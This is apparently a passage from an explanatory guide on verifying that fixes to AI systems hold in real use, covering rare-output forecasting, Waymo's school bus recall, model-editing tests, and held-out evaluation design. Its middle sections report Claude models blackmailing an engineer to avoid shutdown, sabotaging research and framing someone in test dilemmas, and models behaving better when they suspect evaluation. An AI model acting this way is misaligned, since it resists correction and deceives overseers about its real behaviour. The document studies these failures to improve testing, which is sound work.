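For a language model, the checker can look for prompts likely to cause the rare output and weight them in the same way. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both methods worked better than ordinary sampling.

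Extrapolation can still be useful when nobody can say how likely each prompt is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. If that behaviour is producing a specific sentence, a checker can calculate the probability exactly by multiplying the model's probabilities for each word piece, even if the sentence is too unlikely to turn up in a sample. Most queries have a negligible probability of producing the behaviour, and at a large scale most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

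Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit a line to the highest scores in a small sample and extend it to predict the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger one.

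In terms of p, the line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour one time in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 one time in a million. The value of −ln p has fallen from 20.7 to 13.8, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
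|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. The last row of the table is at that limit.

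A checker can make this forecast for both versions. If a safety correction works, the new version's worst probabilities should be lower and should rise more slowly. Before relying on the forecast, the checker should fit it to 1,000 queries and compare its prediction with the results on 10,000. The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the sampled ones. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret 12-letter sequence, the trend will not show this.

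### Waymo's school bus update

Waymo's software fix for how its cars behave around school buses passed validation and went out in stages. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is now investigating the fix.

Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it could classify the waiting car as being in the way and move it. These features had not caused the problem until a release in August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

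A rule can therefore sit unused and harmless in a program until a change elsewhere activates it. An empty correction could start to have an effect in the same way, so a checker should rerun the replay after later releases.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all the affected cars so they would no longer prioritize keeping out of others' way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release contained other improvements around school buses, so comparing the weeks before and after can't isolate the effect of this change. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles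 Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reported that Waymo believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance.

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites a letter in which the district reported 19. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the letter was dated 20 November and gave an average of 1.5 a week. The district said five of the incidents happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, because the rollout continued until 17 November.

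School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more incidents in eight weeks, too few to show whether the rate fell. The average of about 0.6 a week looks like a large improvement, but US schools usually close for about three of those weeks, over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which makes the rate one per school week. Five incidents are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 per school week.

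### The remote assistant's answer

One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause from the defect in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

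It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On this account, the car stopped correctly and moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. The November update may have worked as Waymo designed it to. Tests of the driving software alone could easily miss such a failure, because it also depends on the question the software sends, what the person can see and how they reply. A checker has to treat all of these as part of the system.

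### What the recall query can and cannot show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the regulator's notice, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The notice keeps the total counts confidential. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and, as Claims Journal also reports, what caused the later incidents.

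Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer the regulator's questions (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The recall query could lead to a new or wider recall, but NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so the query doesn't show that the fix failed. Most of the incidents happened after the update, but the cars could still have become safer, depending on how many school buses they met in each period. The table shows one possibility, with invented numbers.

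| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped school buses | 18,000 | 80,000 |
| Incidents from the fault that the update addressed | 15 | 1 |
| Incidents from other causes | 5 | 24 |
| All incidents per 10,000 encounters | 11.1 | 3.1 |

Here 25 of the 45 incidents happened after the update, but the rate fell by almost three quarters and the original fault nearly disappeared. If the cars had met only 15,000 buses after the update and had the same 25 incidents, the rate would have risen to 16.7 per 10,000.

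Public figures for how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses are vague. CBS News reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at a Senate hearing that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. The number of rides is a poor substitute for the number of encounters. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that it provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If 4,000 of those rides include a stopped school bus, a random sample of 3,000 recorded rides would contain about 30 encounters. By the rule of three, a new version that handled all 30 correctly could still fail in up to 10 per cent of such encounters.

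If Waymo's cars have met 3,000 school buses a week over 20 school weeks since March, then no citations in 60,000 encounters would put their citation rate at no more than one in 20,000. The rate of violations could be higher, because a car that passes a bus illegally is cited only if somebody records the violation and pursues it.

The incidents also need to be sorted by type. An NHTSA information request describes a car that came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. A correction for cars that stop and start moving again too early might not change what a car does in that situation.

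Replay could help to separate the causes. Investigators could run the new software on recordings made before the update, up to the moment when the car with the old software moved off, and see whether the new version stays put. For the January incident, they would have to change the remote assistant's answer from "No" to "Yes" and continue in a simulator, because replaying the recording unchanged would only repeat the "No". If the car then waits until the bus withdraws its stop arms, the next correction should address remote assistance.

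## Check that a language model's correction holds outside tests

A correction to a language model often works on inputs like those its maker used for training and testing but fails on the inputs that users send. Such a correction is rarely empty in the strict sense, since users can type almost anything, but if it works only on inputs that testers write, it is little better than the delivery robot's rule for room 8. The checker should therefore count inputs that occur only in tests as situations that never occur.

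The file-deleting agent could learn too narrow a habit, much as the delivery robot could learn to stop only for yellow vests. If the maker trains the agent only on short conversations that open with a request to delete something, it may learn to ask before deleting only when a conversation opens that way. In use, most deletions come up partway through a longer job, where the agent may delete without asking.

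### Edited facts that appear only in the test format

*Model editing* corrects a single fact in a language model by changing some of its weights or by adding a small memory. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tried six editing methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer, and asked again. The edits succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time on the test that editing researchers normally use, but 38.9 per cent of the time when the models answered the same questions freely.

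The usual test makes the task easier in several ways. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Whatever the model writes first, the test replaces it with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. A model that would have named somebody else can still get "Coppola" right and receive partial credit. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so anything the model would have added doesn't count against it.

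Yang and colleagues removed these aids step by step for Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M trains the model on the new fact, ROME and MEMIT alter the weights where the old fact seems to be stored, and WISE and GRACE add a separate memory.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
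| Task instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A judge model marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every method except GRACE, the last step lowered scores the most. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one correctly began with April 1st but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Others kept repeating the right name. Some of the lost marks may therefore reflect untidy answers more than false ones.

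In these results, GRACE came closest to an empty correction. It scored almost perfectly on the usual test, but adding a few words of instruction before the question undid more than half of its edits. Editing researchers also check that an edit leaves unrelated answers alone. After 1,000 edits in a row, GRACE had preserved the answers to all the unrelated questions, but when the models answered freely, they gave the new answer to only about 2 per cent of the edited ones. An edit that did nothing would also get a perfect score on the check of unrelated answers, so such a score is no evidence that an edit works.

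The other methods had trouble with long series of edits too. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate in free answers was about 9 per cent. FT-M reached 40.5 per cent, but it damaged many unrelated answers. In a smaller trial, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five batches, and the model's performance on the first batch declined as they added the later ones. A checker should therefore retest old corrections after installing new ones. The models and editing methods all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the usual test overstates an edit's success in ways that don't depend on the model.

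### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers more often correct a model's behaviour by training it further. Anthropic had found that its Claude language models, when acting as agents with tools in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's research, or framed somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across three such tests.

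The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the tests. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

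The correction almost completely succeeded on its own test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of failures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training on a very different set of conversations, about one twenty-eighth the size, produced the same result on the dilemmas. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice. Claude has no tools and is not in a dilemma itself. The model trained on them also did best in the separate audit.

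Training on conversations unlike the test was not enough by itself. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on the same kind of conversation without this rewriting left misbehaviour at 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons behind good conduct, though they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

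Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a correction that had less effect in situations less like its training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, a second copy on the same number of documents about systems that choose to behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

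| Tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | The copy that read about good behaviour did best, and the one that read about bad behaviour did worst |
| Conversations | The two copies that read documents did about equally well, and as well as or better than the third |
| Tasks for agents | No significant difference on average |

In the middle row, documents with the opposite message improved the model's conversations about as much as the documents about good behaviour did. A checker who had only the first and third copies would wrongly credit the improvement to the message about good behaviour. To find out whether the content of a correction matters, a maker can train another copy on the same kind of material with the content reversed, and use that copy only for testing.

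Anthropic's experiments with documents turned out better. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and in a related experiment the benefit survived later training. The companies used different documents, models and later training, so the results don't show which difference was responsible. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

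*Unlearning* is a correction that trains a model to forget something, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Testers usually measure it by how many questions on the subject the model still answers correctly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score is therefore evidence of how the model answers questions of that kind, and the maker should not report it as proof that the knowledge is gone.

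### What a pass is worth when the model suspects a test

Recent models often consider that they may be under evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. Passing a test is weaker evidence that a correction worked if the model would have behaved well in the test even without it.

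Suppose half of all corrections of a certain kind work in use, and that those that work pass their test 95 per cent of the time. If the ones that don't work pass only 10 per cent of the time, then a correction that passes has a

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

chance of working. Now suppose the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so that corrections that don't work pass 80 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent, which is hardly more than the checker knew before running the test.

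How much a model's behaviour shifts when the prompt mentions a test seems to vary from model to model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence added, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

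Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where agents on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was true and in the other if it was false. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and use. A model may therefore fail a test because it misunderstood the situation, even though the correction works.

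A checker can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It is better to measure both versions in both places and calculate

gap = (new − old, in tests) − (new − old, in use),

where "new" and "old" are the shares of cases in which each version behaves as required. If the old version already behaves well in the tests but not in use, the tests cannot show whether the correction works, and the checker has to rely on a staged release.

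### Building a test set from outside the correction

The most useful inputs come from real use, replayed from just before the decision that the correction concerns. OpenAI built one of its deception tests in a similar way. Its researchers picked ChatGPT conversations that reliably led to deceptive replies, removed identifying details, and had the model under test write the next reply. Another model checked the tested model's reasoning for signs of deception. Conversations picked this way can show whether a correction works on known failures, but they make those failures look far more common than they are. To estimate how often a correction matters, the checker also needs randomly chosen conversations.

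Logs contain few examples of rare requests, so people who did not make the correction should write more. They should see the acceptance criterion but not the training data or the maker's tests, because seeing those would tend to make them copy the maker's phrasing. They also need to know how real users talk to the product. For example, AISI based its benchmark RealityTest on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and covered five languages in text and speech.

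The set has to stay unpublished, because it may otherwise end up in a later model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that their models had never been trained on the blackmail scenarios, because both models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios.

A low score on this set shows that a correction lapses, but not why. For that, the checker takes the maker's own tests and changes one thing at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with the edited facts:

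- **Wording.** Somebody else rewrites each request. On one standard set of facts, edited models gave the new answer 56 per cent of the time when the question used the wording of the edit, and 28 per cent when it was reworded.
- **Language.** A fluent speaker checks each translation, because a mistranslated request may no longer call for the new behaviour.
- **Length.** The request comes late in a real session, after dozens of messages and tool results.
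- **Tools.** The model has the tools that it has in the product. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues largely blame this gap for the blackmail.
- **Name and instructions.** Companies often give a model their own product's name. In one of Anthropic's dilemmas, Claude misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something else.

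The checker must test only variations that occur in use. If an agent's users write only in English and Hindi, a failure in Finnish is no reason to reject the correction. The checker should also judge the model's whole answer or completed task, because the edited models often went wrong after a correct start.

### Reading the results

Suppose we accept the new version of the file-deleting agent only if, when it is about to delete files without approval, it asks first at least 80 percentage points more often than the old version. The table gives invented results, with 200 cases in each row.

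| Test | Old version asks | New version asks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own test | 4% | 95% |
| Same requests, reworded | 4% | 92% |
| Same requests, in the users' other languages | 5% | 88% |
| Same requests, late in a long session | 5% | 81% |
| Same requests, with a command line instead of the file tool | 5% | 22% |
| Held-out cases from real use | 5% | 40% |
| Held-out cases where the user has already approved | 2% | 3% |

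The correction gains 91 points on the maker's test, easily meeting the criterion, but only 35 on the held-out cases, where it fails. With 200 cases, chance could move the 40 per cent by about 7 points either way, which is far too little to change that result. The correction still has some effect, because the agent now asks on many real occasions when it used to delete without asking.

An agent that asked before every deletion would score 100 per cent in every row except the last, but it would exasperate its users. The last row shows that this agent hardly ever asks when it already has approval, so it has learned something more precise than asking every time.

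The middle rows point to the cause. New wording, other languages and long sessions each cost a little, but taking away the file tool costs 73 points. Sorting the 200 held-out cases by how the agent was about to delete the files confirms this:

| Method of deletion | Cases | Old version asked | New version asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed command | 120 | 6 | 24 |
| File tool | 60 | 3 | 54 |
| Script that the agent wrote | 20 | 1 | 2 |
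| All | 200 | 10 | 80 |

With the file tool, the correction works nearly as well in use as in the maker's test. It fails with commands and scripts, which the maker's test leaves out. The maker should extend the training to them, or add a software rule that intercepts deletions however the agent makes them.

The old version's column is essential for judging how much the correction changed. If the old version had asked in 38 per cent of the held-out cases, the new version's 40 per cent would mean that the correction does almost nothing in use. The right repair also depends on the middle rows. If rewording alone had brought the score down to 40 per cent, the agent would probably have learned the maker's phrases, and more training examples in those phrases would not help.

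Once the maker has studied the 120 failures and trained on them, the set they came from no longer counts as held out. A score of 95 per cent on it would be no better evidence than the 95 per cent on the maker's own test, so the outside writers have to supply a new set for the next attempt.

### Corrections that carry over, and corrections that should stay narrow

Some corrections do generalise. The advice conversations improved Claude's behaviour in dilemmas that looked nothing like them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round a model's safety training. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7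 times as large. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which may have kept them from tailoring their methods to any one of them. All ten failures already had good public tests, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

Whether a correction holds outside tests can depend on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents about a different statement of how it should behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. A held-out result therefore applies only to the model tested, and a developer who makes the same correction to the next model has to repeat the test.

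Other corrections are narrow on purpose. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against the test when the problem is narrow, such as one trick for getting round a model's safety training. They object to doing this for blackmail because they see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader fault.

A correction may apply to only one subject, but it should hold however people raise that subject. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives last year's refund period, 30 days, and the shop corrects it to say 14. Its answers to a test set about delivery times should not change. But it should say 14 days in every wording and language that customers use, and at the end of a long complaint as well as at the start. If it says 14 days only when a customer asks "What is your refund period?", most customers will still be told 30 days.
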